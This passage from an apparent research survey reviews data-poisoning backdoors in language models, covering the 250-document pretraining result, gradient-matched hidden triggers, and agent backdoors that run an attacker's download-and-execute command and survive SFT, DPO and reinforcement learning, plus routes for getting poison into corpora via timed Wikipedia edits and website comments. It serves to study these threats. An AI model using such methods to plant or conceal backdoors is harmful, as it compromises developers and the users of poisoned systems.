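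The team tested the jailbreak only at a 0.1% poisoning rate and only in undertrained models, so it may have failed because the models were too weak or because it needed more poison. A run with ten times as much poison, or with a fully trained model, would help separate these explanations. We also can't tell from this experiment how safety training would have affected a jailbreak that worked.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* tested models that had been through full pretraining. Poisoning 2% of the 4,500 refusal examples used in SFT gave a jailbreak backdoor an ASR above 90%, so a capable model learns this behavior from very little data. The clean DPO that suppressed this backdoor also used HH-RLHF data. Safety training can therefore deactivate a working jailbreak backdoor, at least one planted during SFT. If this also holds for backdoors planted in pretraining, better models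 might learn the jailbreak easily and then lose it during safety training, but none of these experiments tested a capable model with a jailbreak backdoor planted in pretraining.

### How little poison was enough

Pretraining is expensive, so the team used only their strongest attack, denial of service, to look for the minimum amount of poison needed. They trained models of all five sizes at poisoning rates of 0.1%, 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001%. At 0.01%, the backdoor worked about as well as at 0.1%. It still clearly survived SFT and DPO at 0.001%, or one token in every 100,000.

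This figure is a minimum for the easiest behavior and shouldn't be applied to the others. The team tested no rate below 0.1% for context extraction or belief manipulation. It's also unclear whether the share of poisoned tokens matters or the amount, because every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so a rate of 0.001% always meant a million poisoned tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, later varied the two separately and found that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share. They reused the denial-of-service attack because it is easy to measure during pretraining, whereas a jailbreak often can't be measured without some fine-tuning.

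Larger models were more vulnerable to context extraction, but vulnerability to the other attacks showed no clear pattern with size. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues suggested that larger models pick up malicious patterns more readily. In the conference version, they instead pointed to larger models being better at following instructions, but they tested neither explanation.

The lack of a pattern in the other attacks is only weak evidence about the effect of model size, because the models hardly differed in ability. The average benchmark score rose only from 47% in the smallest model to 51% in the largest, although the largest had more than eleven times as many parameters. A family of fully trained models would cover a much wider range. The team also seems to have trained just one model for each combination of setting and size, since its planned release of 105 checkpoints covers seven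 poisoning settings, five sizes and three stages of training. Small differences between sizes could therefore be due to chance.

Undertraining could bias the main result in either direction. A full OLMo run uses twenty times as much text and might produce a model that learns complicated backdoors more easily, or one that is harder to change with the same amount of poison. All four attacks also concern what a chatbot writes. Hu and colleagues point out that such tests don't show whether poisoned pretraining data can make an agent take a harmful action.

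### A replication inside a shared training run

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated two of the attacks in a single pretraining run that combined ten unrelated experiments, so they didn't have to train a separate model for each. Their main model had 1.5 billion parameters, used the newer OLMo 2 design and trained on 210 billion tokens, about twice as many as in the original study. The experiments changed 1.8% of this data in total. Besides the poison, the experiments' changes included math problems, leaked benchmark questions and texts about invented facts.

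They used the original team's code to plant context extraction at a rate of 0.1% and denial of service at 0.01%, each with its own trigger. They left out the jailbreak and belief manipulation. Their control was a model trained the same way without any of the ten experiments.

Each trigger significantly increased its target behavior in the poisoned model but not in the control, and the two models behaved alike without a trigger. One model can therefore hold two separate backdoors at once. Neither this poisoning nor any of the other experiments noticeably harmed the model's general ability. The poisoned model scored 55.2% on 10,000 benchmark questions kept out of training, compared with 55.5% for the control.

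Because ten experiments were combined, one could have influenced the result of another. For example, the training data included other strange material, such as conversations that ended in long runs of rare tokens, which might have made the model more or less receptive to a trigger made of unusual characters. To check for such interactions, Bordt and Pawelczyk took a partly trained control model, trained it briefly on the data from one experiment at a time, and measured the outcomes of the others. They found no significant interactions, though the check was much shorter than the full run and could have missed one that develops slowly.

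They also trained models of 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters on the same data. Context extraction worked even at 179 million parameters, less than a third of the size at which the original backdoor had been less effective than the handcrafted attack. This supports the view that a small model can learn the backdoor and that the original comparison was a demanding one. Across the ten experiments, the effects generally grew with model size.

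The shared run also suggests that the timing of the poison may matter. In another of the ten experiments, the model saw one batch of ordinary text only once. Its loss on that text dropped sharply, then gradually returned to the level of a model that had never seen it. Repetition made the effect last longer. Benchmark questions that appeared 144 times early in the run still had a measurable effect about 150 billion tokens later. In both poisoning studies, the poison was spread over all of pretraining, so the model was still seeing poisoned examples near the end. If an attacker's documents all came early, the backdoor might be weaker, especially if there were only a few of them.

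In their replication, Bordt and Pawelczyk tested their models straight after pretraining, with no SFT or DPO. They confirmed that small amounts of poison can plant these two backdoors in a base model, but they did not test whether the backdoors survive the training that turns it into a chatbot. Since they released their checkpoints, another team could run the missing stages without repeating pretraining.

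## How few poisoned documents are enough: the 250-document experiment

In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues held that number fixed while the clean data grew more than twentyfold, and 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor at every size they tried. They learned much less about how long the backdoor lasts.

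### 72 models and three doses of poison

The team trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio that roughly minimizes loss for a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. This gave eight combinations of model size and dataset size, with datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each number, for a total of 72 models.

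The backdoor was again denial of service. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The team scattered these documents at random throughout training. To test a model, they had it continue 300 held-out passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly degraded.

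The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, so the threshold for this backdoor lies somewhere between those numbers. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training.

### Why the count matters more than the share

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of the data this is at each size, and how many such documents an attacker would need to reach a fixed share of 0.001%.

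| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 71 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 238 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 833 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1,548 |

The poisoned documents' share of the training data did not decide whether the attack worked. It failed on the smallest model with 100 documents, which made up 0.0014% of the data, but worked on the largest model with 250 documents, which made up about a ninth of that share.

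An attacker who had to poison 0.001% of a 10-trillion-token corpus would need 100 million tokens, or about 60,000 documents like these. That number would rise as each new generation of models trained on more data. If 250 documents are enough, a larger corpus instead makes the attack easier, because it draws on more places where someone could put them. However, 10 trillion tokens is almost 40 times the largest dataset in the experiment, so applying the result to it is an extrapolation.

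Extra clean text does little to dilute the poison, probably because it almost never contains the trigger. More clean training could still erode the backdoor, but larger models also learn more from each example. The larger models in the main runs also had more data, so these two effects might have cancelled out. The runs on half and twice the usual data partly test this, and in them a fourfold difference in clean text at the same model size mattered little.

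*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar pattern. The team trained small models on text that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They fixed the share of poison and gave each model about 40 tokens per parameter, so the amount of poison can be calculated. The last column shows how much more often the pretrained model preferred the attacker's company than a clean model of the same size did.

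| Model | Poisoning rate | Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Similar amounts of poison had similar effects, even at rates that differed by a factor of ten.

The share of poisoned documents does matter for a model's general quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that the increase in perplexity on clean text follows a power law, Δ ≈ C εᵃ, where ε is the poisoning rate. In a simple smooth model, *a* would be 2, because poison shifts the weights in proportion to ε, and a small shift away from a minimum raises the loss in proportion to the square of the shift. The measured exponent wasn't a whole number and changed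 with model size and training time. The experiments used much higher poisoning rates than backdoor studies do and didn't test a backdoor. But if this power law and the 250-document result both hold at scale, the same 250 documents would do less harm to ordinary performance as the corpus grows while the backdoor stayed just as strong, so a drop in general quality would be a poor warning sign.

### What changes the number

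The number of poisoned samples needed can vary with how they are spread across training, so 250 is not a fixed threshold. Souly and colleagues tried a different backdoor on Pythia, an open model family whose developers released checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Starting from the halfway checkpoint of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, they continued training on data that taught it to switch from English to German after the trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, but the model needed more in total when each batch contained more of them. The team suggests that a model must take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data. Samples in the same batch share a step, though a real attacker's documents would rarely end up in the same batch.

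In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the dataset. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, and included an equal number of examples in which it refused such requests without the trigger. Increasing the whole dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, where the German backdoor exceeded an 80% attack success rate with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

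For that last experiment, the team fitted the formula

ASR ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones. Reaching a given ASR requires a particular value of 0.9^β · ln(n/2). When n rises from 1,000 to 100,000, ln(n/2) rises from 6.2 to 10.8, and about five more poisoned examples make up for it, since 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. The formula is only good for the trend. An automated search picked it from many that fit almost as well, and it puts the 80% mark at a little over 30 poisoned examples, below the number the team actually reports.

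Learning rate mattered far more than dataset size. With 1,000 examples, the GPT-3.5 attack needed 20 poisoned ones at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest.

### How the backdoor decays under clean training

The main runs provide little evidence about how quickly the backdoor fades, because poisoned documents appeared in the training data until near the end. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens with 250 poisoned documents spread among them, or about one per billion tokens. When the team tested it, it had therefore probably trained on only about a billion clean tokens since the last poisoned document. Some effect of each document presumably lasted through these gaps, since otherwise the backdoor could not have built up.

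To test persistence in the Pythia experiments, the team waited until the German backdoor had reached an ASR of about 100%, then continued pretraining on clean data alone for at least 1,700 steps. The ASR fell slowly, and how it fell depended on which of three mixtures of poisoned and clean batches they had used. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger later, so durability can't be judged from a single measurement. Having tested only three mixtures, the team declined to say which way of spreading the poison makes a backdoor last.

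The minimum test of 1,700 steps covered about 3.6 billion tokens. A Pythia model poisoned halfway through training would still have about 72,000 steps left, so the test covered only about 2% of the remaining training.

In an appendix, the team tested whether poison works better early or late in pretraining. They took checkpoints from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of a 143,000-step run and trained each on batches containing only poisoned samples. At the same learning rate, four batches produced a high attack success rate (ASR) at every checkpoint, so earlier training on clean text didn't protect the model. However, four batches contain about 4,000 samples, far more than the 250 documents used in the main experiment.

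They then gave the latest checkpoint five poisoned batches and finished the run on clean data. The ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it fell about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. The poison had also made the model switch to German for some strings that resembled the trigger, but clean training quickly corrected this. As in the adversarial training of the sleeper agents, further training made the backdoor more precise and therefore harder to find by accident. The experiment shows how easily an early checkpoint can be poisoned, but not how much of the effect would remain at the end of pretraining, because the team did not run the rest of pretraining after poisoning that checkpoint.

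Clean fine-tuning weakened the backdoor more. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on another 100,000 harmless examples brought the ASR close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The weight changes from this further training apparently destroyed the backdoor, even though they weren't aimed at it.

Twenty poisoned examples were enough to implant the backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, even though the early backdoor had to survive all the harmless training that followed. Poison placed at the end also took fewer examples to work when less harmless data came before it. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation, but suggest that earlier harmless training somehow makes the backdoor harder to learn.

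### What post-training might do

Souly and colleagues say they did not assess whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training. The paper therefore shows that 250 documents can backdoor a pretrained model, but not that they can backdoor a finished chatbot.

A small simulation tested safety training on the German backdoor. The unwanted switch to German stood for harmful behavior, so the safety training taught the model to answer in English even when the user wrote in German. About 2,000 such examples reduced the Pythia model's ASR to almost zero, with or without ordinary instruction tuning beforehand. For GPT-3.5, 50 to 100 examples were enough to cut ASR sharply, and it ended below 30%.

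This test favors the defender, because the new data directly opposes the target behavior, and a developer who didn't suspect a German backdoor would have no reason to include such data. The team also didn't check whether the backdoor would return after more training, as the sleeper agents' backdoor did when researchers undid the pirate training.

A gibberish backdoor might survive better, since it survived SFT and DPO in the earlier study by Zhang, Rando and colleagues. But the smallest dose at which it clearly survived was a million tokens, more than twice what 250 documents contain, so survival at the 250-document dose is a guess even for this simple behavior. More complicated behaviors may also need more poison, a question Hu and colleagues later studied with agents.

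### How poisoned documents get into a corpus

All of these experiments put the poison directly into the training data, but a real attacker has to get it there through the web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this through Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, which are made by copying articles in a predictable order. An attacker can therefore work out when a given article will be copied and edit it just beforehand. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot keeps the bad version.

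Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens in this way, or about 0.27% of the tokens in Dolma, an open pretraining corpus. The 0.27% figure depends heavily on the corpus. It implies that Wikipedia supplies about 4% of Dolma's tokens, whereas Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in the newer Dolma 3. The difference hardly matters to an attacker who needs 250 documents, because Wikipedia has millions of articles.

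Graf and colleagues looked at a less obvious route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most of the text in open corpora, and replaced real comments with their own. They then ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3. Of the pages in the archive, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page would reach the corpus is therefore

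0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

and getting 250 poisoned pages into the corpus would take about 190,000 attempts. Allowing for error, Graf and colleagues say 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

This estimate probably makes the attack look too easy. A planted comment averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 comments contain only about 3% as much text as the 250 documents in the pretraining experiment. Matching that amount of text would take more than 8,000 comments and, at the same success rate, over 6 million attempts. Nobody knows whether the number of documents or the number of tokens matters, because Souly and colleagues didn't vary the length of their documents. For ethical reasons, Graf and colleagues also didn't post any comments on live sites, where spam filters would have blocked some of them. Fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments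 allowed people to post without an account.

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it, which is a strong defense against gibberish. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rephrase poisoned pages, the random characters of a denial-of-service attack survived in 1.2% of documents, and the trigger of a jailbreak attack in 6.7%. False or biased claims survived in 65.3%, presumably because a faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning.

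Those claims then lost most of their effect in post-training. In the largest model (1.3 billion parameters), a 0.1% poisoning rate raised the preference for the attacker's company by 19.0 points after pretraining but only 2.6 points after SFT. The remaining 2.6 points could be chance, since the test had 20 held-out comparisons for each pair of companies. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect.

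People already publish text meant to spoil training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of tools that opponents of AI use against web crawlers. Some trap a crawler in endless generated pages, and one, Poison Fountain, supplies plausible text and code with deliberate errors. Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three such sources in the first half of 2026, and one generated page ended up in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset.

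These documents contain no trigger and aren't known to have planted anything, but they show that the filters check a document's form, not whether its content is true. About two thirds of the code samples from Poison Fountain were defective, yet 93.6% of its code passed a standard set of filters, compared with 95.0% of real code. For pages from one kind of crawler trap, adding a period to the end of each paragraph raised the share that survived filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%.

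### Winter Soldier: a trigger that never appears in the data

A developer who searched the training data for a known trigger might find nothing, even if the model had learned the backdoor from that data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) made models learn a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither sequence appeared in the training data. They intended the method for people who publish datasets, who could use the secret to check whether a company had trained on their data.

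The method works by matching gradients. Bouaziz and colleagues first trained a model of their own and computed the gradient that would teach it the secret. They then searched for other sequences of tokens whose gradient pointed in nearly the same direction, by maximizing

cos( ∇L_secret , ∇L_poison )

A new model that trains on these sequences takes steps much like those it would have taken on the secret itself.

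The team tested this on models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, trained from scratch with less than 0.005% poisoned tokens. The test counted how often the right token was among the model's most likely predictions, for example the top 20 out of 49,136. In the largest model, the probability of getting the observed result by chance was below 10⁻⁵⁵. This is evidence that the model learned something, but not that it reliably produces the secret response. A given token lands in the top 20 by chance only about 0.04% of the time, so even two hits among 20 secret tokens would have a probability of about 3 in 100,000. Putting the secret directly into the training data still worked better.

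The attacker needs the same tokenizer as the target model and enough computing power to train a similar model first. Poison made with a model of one size also worked on models of other sizes. But the poisoned sequences look like word salad, and a standard quality classifier rated every one as low quality, so a developer who filters for quality would probably remove them without knowing about the secret. Bouaziz and colleagues tested only pretrained models and left the question of whether the poison survives post-training to future work.

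## Pretraining poison that survives the training of a command-line agent

A poisoned agent can do more damage than the chatbots in the earlier pretraining studies, which could only write bad answers, because another program runs the agent's output as commands. Hu and colleagues ran the first experiment that followed the effects of poisoned pretraining data through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning into a working agent. When the trigger was ordinary text, their largest model wrote the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string.

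### Building the agent

The team trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, using the design of Qwen3, an open model family. The attacker wrote 0.1% of these tokens, or about 100 million. For each combination of size, trigger and type of poison, the team trained three models with different random seeds.

The target behavior was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The rare-string trigger would hardly ever occur naturally, so an attacker would have to plant it in something the agent reads, such as a log file or a support ticket. The ordinary-text trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user with such a folder would type without the attacker's help.

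All the post-training data was clean. SFT used about 135,000 examples, half of them on terminal commands, plus 15,000 safety examples. DPO used 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers. For reinforcement learning, the team used GRPO (group relative policy optimization) on 200 shell tasks whose answers a program could check. The model writes 16 answers to each task, and the advantage of each answer is its score minus the average score of the other 15:

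Aᵢ = rᵢ − (1/15) Σ_{j≠i} rⱼ

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

The team measured the backdoor by searching the model's answers for the attacker's command and did not count how often a computer ran it. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked a sample and judged that 98.5% of the commands from the ordinary-text trigger and 93.7% of those from the rare string would work if pasted into a shell.

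### The backdoor from stage to stage

The table shows the average attack success rate of the three 4-billion-parameter models after each stage. The poison in their pretraining data stated the rule in prose.

| After | Ordinary text, Pass@32 | Ordinary text, Pass@1 | Rare string, Pass@32 | Rare string, Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| SFT | 92.0% | 48.7% | 13.1% | 2.2% |
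| DPO | 91.3% | 48.3% | 13.8% | 2.3% |
| GRPO | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Clean SFT made the backdoor far more visible. The base model had not learned to answer a request with a command, so it scored close to zero even on ordinary shell tasks. Pretraining had linked the trigger to the attacker's command, and SFT then taught the model to respond in a format that could reveal the link. Someone who tested only the base model could easily have missed the backdoor. In the one exception, the 30.2% average comes from one model at 85.0% and two below 5%, so a base model can sometimes produce the command without SFT. It is unclear why the models differed.

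Because the success rate started low, its rise also doesn't rule out damage from SFT, which might have weakened the link considerably while teaching the format.

DPO was a mild test. It updated the weights roughly 220 times, compared with about 11,000 in SFT, at a fortieth of SFT's peak learning rate, and its data concerned harmful requests rather than shell commands. In the experiment where clean DPO suppressed a jailbreak backdoor, the preference data directly opposed the planted behavior, which may partly explain why the two results differ.

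A single answer contained the command about half the time with the ordinary-text trigger, but less than 2% of the time with the rare string.

Repeated tries also help an attacker less than the average success rate would suggest. In the rare-string model that did best, 3.96% of individual answers contained the command. If every prompt had the same chance, about 73% of prompts would have produced it at least once in 32 tries, but only 20% did. The backdoor worked fairly often on a minority of prompts and hardly at all on the rest, so an agent that gets the same request repeatedly may never produce the command.

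After post-training, the poisoned models never wrote the attacker's command on 300 ordinary shell tasks, and they solved those tasks as well as the clean models did.

### Why reinforcement learning left it in place

GRPO raised the success rate slightly in the headline result but lowered the average in the other five combinations of model size and trigger. For the rare string, the rate fell from 6.9% to 4.0% in the 1.7-billion-parameter models and from 3.9% to 2.1% in the smallest models. Each average covers only three models, so the sizes of these drops are uncertain, but GRPO does seem to have made the weaker backdoors slightly less effective.

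GRPO can only penalize answers that the model writes during training, and on clean shell tasks the poisoned models almost never wrote the attacker's command. The reward therefore couldn't distinguish a backdoored agent from a clean one. The adversarial training of the sleeper agents had the same limitation, because the real trigger never appeared there either.

Reinforcement learning may also disturb old behavior less than SFT does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, science questions and tool use, once with SFT and once with GRPO. At the same level of performance on the new task, the GRPO models kept much more of their ability on unrelated benchmarks. They explain that reinforcement learning reweights answers the model already gives, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model, while SFT pulls the model toward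 outside answers that may be quite unlike its own.

They measured that closeness by the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task, and a curve based on it accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO forgets less than SFT, but reported a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, or about 27% of the variation. So the finding that GRPO forgets less looks firmer than the explanation for it. Neither paper tested a backdoor, and a rule that the model almost never uses might not fade the way general knowledge does.

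The reinforcement learning was also brief, with ten passes over 200 tasks, or about 60 batches. Each task needed only one reply, and a penalty discouraged the model from moving far from its starting point. A commercial agent might train on long tasks in many different environments, which would change the weights more.

In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence from agents that carry out longer coding tasks. They planted a backdoor by SFT on poisoned records of coding sessions, which made the agents worse at coding, and then used reinforcement learning to repair the damage. The backdoor survived the repair, with attack success of up to 96.2%. But the attacker ran the reinforcement learning and could adjust the reward to protect the backdoor. The experiment shows that a backdoor can coexist with successful training on long tasks, but it might survive less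 well if an unsuspecting developer ran the training.

### Documents that state a rule and documents that show it

The team wrote two kinds of poison. Demonstrations were dialogues in which a request contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the attacker's command. Declarations stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as in a commit message. Both kinds made up 0.1% of the training tokens. The table gives Pass@32 after GRPO.

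| Model | Ordinary text, declarations | Ordinary text, demonstrations | Rare string, declarations | Rare string, demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 0.3% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 3.2% | 10.5% | 0.0% |

The demonstrations were far less effective in every comparison, even though they look much more like the situation in which the team tested the agent. This is bad for defenders, because a filter can look for strange agent transcripts in web text, but a sentence in a programmer's note has little that a filter could detect.

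Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach the model a response pattern, whereas declarations teach it something like a belief. Clean post-training contains many dialogues, which can overwrite the response pattern, but nothing that contradicts the belief, so the model can still apply the belief in whatever format SFT teaches it.

The results fit this hypothesis but don't show any overwriting. The demonstration models scored at or near zero straight after pretraining, so SFT had no working backdoor to remove. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with their jailbreak. A simple check would be to prompt the base model in the same dialogue format as the poison. If the trigger worked there and stopped working after SFT, that would support the overwriting hypothesis.

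The declarations were also more varied than the demonstrations, with 50 styles compared to 20, and variety alone might help a model connect the trigger with the command in new settings. A fair comparison would use the same number of styles for both kinds of poison and have the command appear equally often in each.

A more direct test of the belief hypothesis would be to ask the finished agent, in plain language, what command such a path calls for. If the agent had absorbed a belief, it should be able to state the rule and draw conclusions from it. The team could then fine-tune one copy of the agent on prose that denies the rule, and another on dialogues with harmless replies to the trigger. If a belief drives the backdoor, training on the prose should remove the backdoor, and the removal should carry over to the agent's commands.

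Research on implanting false facts suggests another possible reason for the gap. *Believe It or Not* (2025) revised a set of synthetic documents in different ways before fine-tuning models on them. Implanting worked much better when the documents were consistent with one another and stated the false fact directly. Making them realistic mattered much less, and the apparent credibility of their sources had little effect. Declarations are direct almost by definition, so directness may account for much of their advantage.

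Demonstrations can work in other settings. Zhang and colleagues used imitation chats to plant gibberish and prompt-copying that survived SFT and DPO, though neither behavior required the model to recall an exact command. Syros and colleagues used demonstrations in which the agent acknowledged the trigger in its reasoning before acting. Without that reasoning, the attack almost never succeeded. This loosely supports the idea that spelling out the connection helps, although they studied fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

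### Why the ordinary trigger did better

The ordinary-text trigger didn't depend on memorized paths. For the 4-billion-parameter models, the success rate after SFT was 92.0% on the paths in the main test, all of which were absent from the poison, and 92.2% on paths the models had seen. The models had learned the general pattern, so listing the paths in the training data wouldn't identify every input that triggers the backdoor.

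It is less clear that ordinary text makes a better trigger than a rare string, because the team tested the two on different tasks. The ordinary paths appeared in requests to set up a machine, and one published example asks the agent to use a remote setup script. A clean agent might well download and run something in reply, so the backdoor only had to supply the attacker's address. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, such as checking which files had changed recently. The team excluded download and installation requests from these tasks, so the backdoor had to introduce a command that made no sense for the task. The rare string's position in the prompt mattered little. In the largest models, placing it at a random point in the request gave 12.5%, compared with 10.5% when it came in a separate block of text.

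The ordinary-text test also lacks a control in which the poisoned models receive the setup requests with a neutral path. The team ran a similar control for the rare string, replacing it with a neutral identifier to see whether the command still appeared. Clean models never produced the attacker's address on the original requests, so the poison certainly causes the behavior. But the agent might respond partly to the kind of request and not only to the word in the path. If so, the backdoor would also fire for some users who never typed the trigger, and the reported false trigger rate would be too low.

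### Larger models and lucky runs

The declarations succeeded more often in larger models with both triggers. On single answers, the success rate with the ordinary-text trigger rose from 0.7% in the smallest models to 10.9% and then 50.9% as model size increased. Every model trained on the same amount of text and poison, so the larger ones learned more from the same documents.

Results also varied widely with the random seed. After GRPO, the three 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% at Pass@32 with the ordinary-text trigger, and the smallest models ranged from 0.5% to 30.6%. The three 4-billion-parameter models were more consistent, at 87.9% to 96.7%. All three scored higher than every smaller model, so their higher rates with this trigger are probably not due to the seed. Hu and colleagues expect production models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable. That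 is plausible, but results from three small sizes are limited evidence about models that large.

### Fewer poisoned documents

To see how little poison was enough, the team trained 4-billion-parameter models with fewer declarations and the rare-string trigger, using one seed for each amount. The finished agent produced the command on 0.8% of prompts with 50,000 documents (0.01% of the tokens) and on 1.4% with 2,500 documents (0.0005%).

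The second figure, 1.4%, is 14 of 1,000 prompts, or about 22 of 32,000 individual answers. The same agent never produced the command without the trigger, so a trace of the backdoor had survived. But twenty times less poison shouldn't give a stronger backdoor, and Hu and colleagues attribute the reversal to chance. The rate in the 2,500-document model also fell from 0.6% after SFT to 0.3% after DPO, then rose to 1.4%. The attack succeeded more often in the comparison run at 0.1% poison than in the other two main seeds, so it probably weakens less sharply with less poison than the results table suggests.

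The documents were short, at about 200 tokens each, which matters when comparing them with those in the earlier pretraining studies.

| Experiment | Planted behavior | Poisoned tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | gibberish | 1 million | clearly survived SFT and DPO |
| Souly and colleagues | gibberish | 420,000 (250 documents) | worked after pretraining; realistic post-training untested |
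| Hu and colleagues | command, rare string | 500,000 (2,500 documents) | 1.4% of prompts after GRPO |
| Hu and colleagues | command, ordinary text | 50,000 (250 documents) | 0.0% of prompts after GRPO |

With a similar number of tokens, gibberish was much easier to plant than a working command. The 250 documents meant to plant the command had no effect in any of the five models the team tried. But those documents contained only about an eighth as much text as the 250 used by Souly and colleagues, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the difficulty of the behavior.

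The effect of the amount of poison is still poorly understood. In one of the extra runs, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 rare-string documents reached 20.8% after GRPO. The three main models of that size had seen about ten times as many such documents among 100 billion tokens, yet the best of them reached 9.4%. The smaller amount of clean text may have helped the backdoor, or the result may have been due to chance. The team also never tested the stronger, ordinary-text trigger on the largest model with any amount of poison between 250 documents and the full 0.1%, so the trigger's threshold could lie anywhere in that range.

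### From this agent to a commercial one

The models were small and went straight from pretraining to SFT. Many developers now add midtraining, which gives extra weight to high-quality data, and nobody knows whether the backdoor would survive it. The agent in the tests also wrote only a single reply. A commercial agent works through many steps, and it may notice that a strange command has nothing to do with its task, or ask the user before running it.

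The planted command was always essentially the same string, which makes it easier to stop than a behavior that adapts to its surroundings, such as adding a subtle flaw suited to whatever program the agent is editing. Hu and colleagues did not show that pretraining poison can plant an adaptive behavior of this kind. They recommend checking each command before it runs and restricting what the agent may do, since these defenses work even if the developer never finds the trigger.

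## Fine-tuning by users after a compromised model is released

The attackers in the pretraining experiments could only add documents to someone else's data. An attacker who releases a model controls every weight in it, can use any training method, and can test the backdoor before publishing. Many users then fine-tune the model on their own clean data, and an ordinary backdoor often fades when they do. Researchers have built backdoors that resist this fine-tuning, and others that stay hidden until users fine-tune the model.

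### An early attack on BERT

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, attacked BERT, a small language model that developers fine-tuned for jobs such as sorting reviews by sentiment. The attacker publishes poisoned weights and wants every classifier built from them to call a text positive, harmless or not spam whenever it contains a rare string of letters. If FT(θ) stands for the weights after the user's fine-tuning, the attacker wants to minimize

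L_plant( FT(θ) )

but doesn't know what FT will do. The naive solution is to minimize L_plant(θ), the loss before fine-tuning, and hope for the best. This plant can fade because nothing stops the planted gradient and the user's gradient from conflicting. Kurita and colleagues added a penalty for that conflict:

L_plant(θ) + λ max( 0, −∇L_plant · ∇L_clean )

The penalty is zero when the gradients agree and grows as they diverge. The attacker estimates ∇L_clean from data for a similar task.

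Their second measure relied on the trigger being rare. BERT stores a vector for each token, and fine-tuning barely updates the vector of a token that rarely appears in the user's data. A common word would make a poor trigger because it would activate the backdoor by accident and fine-tuning would overwrite its vector. Before training the backdoor, the team replaced the trigger's vector with the average vector of ten words typical of the target class, such as "great".

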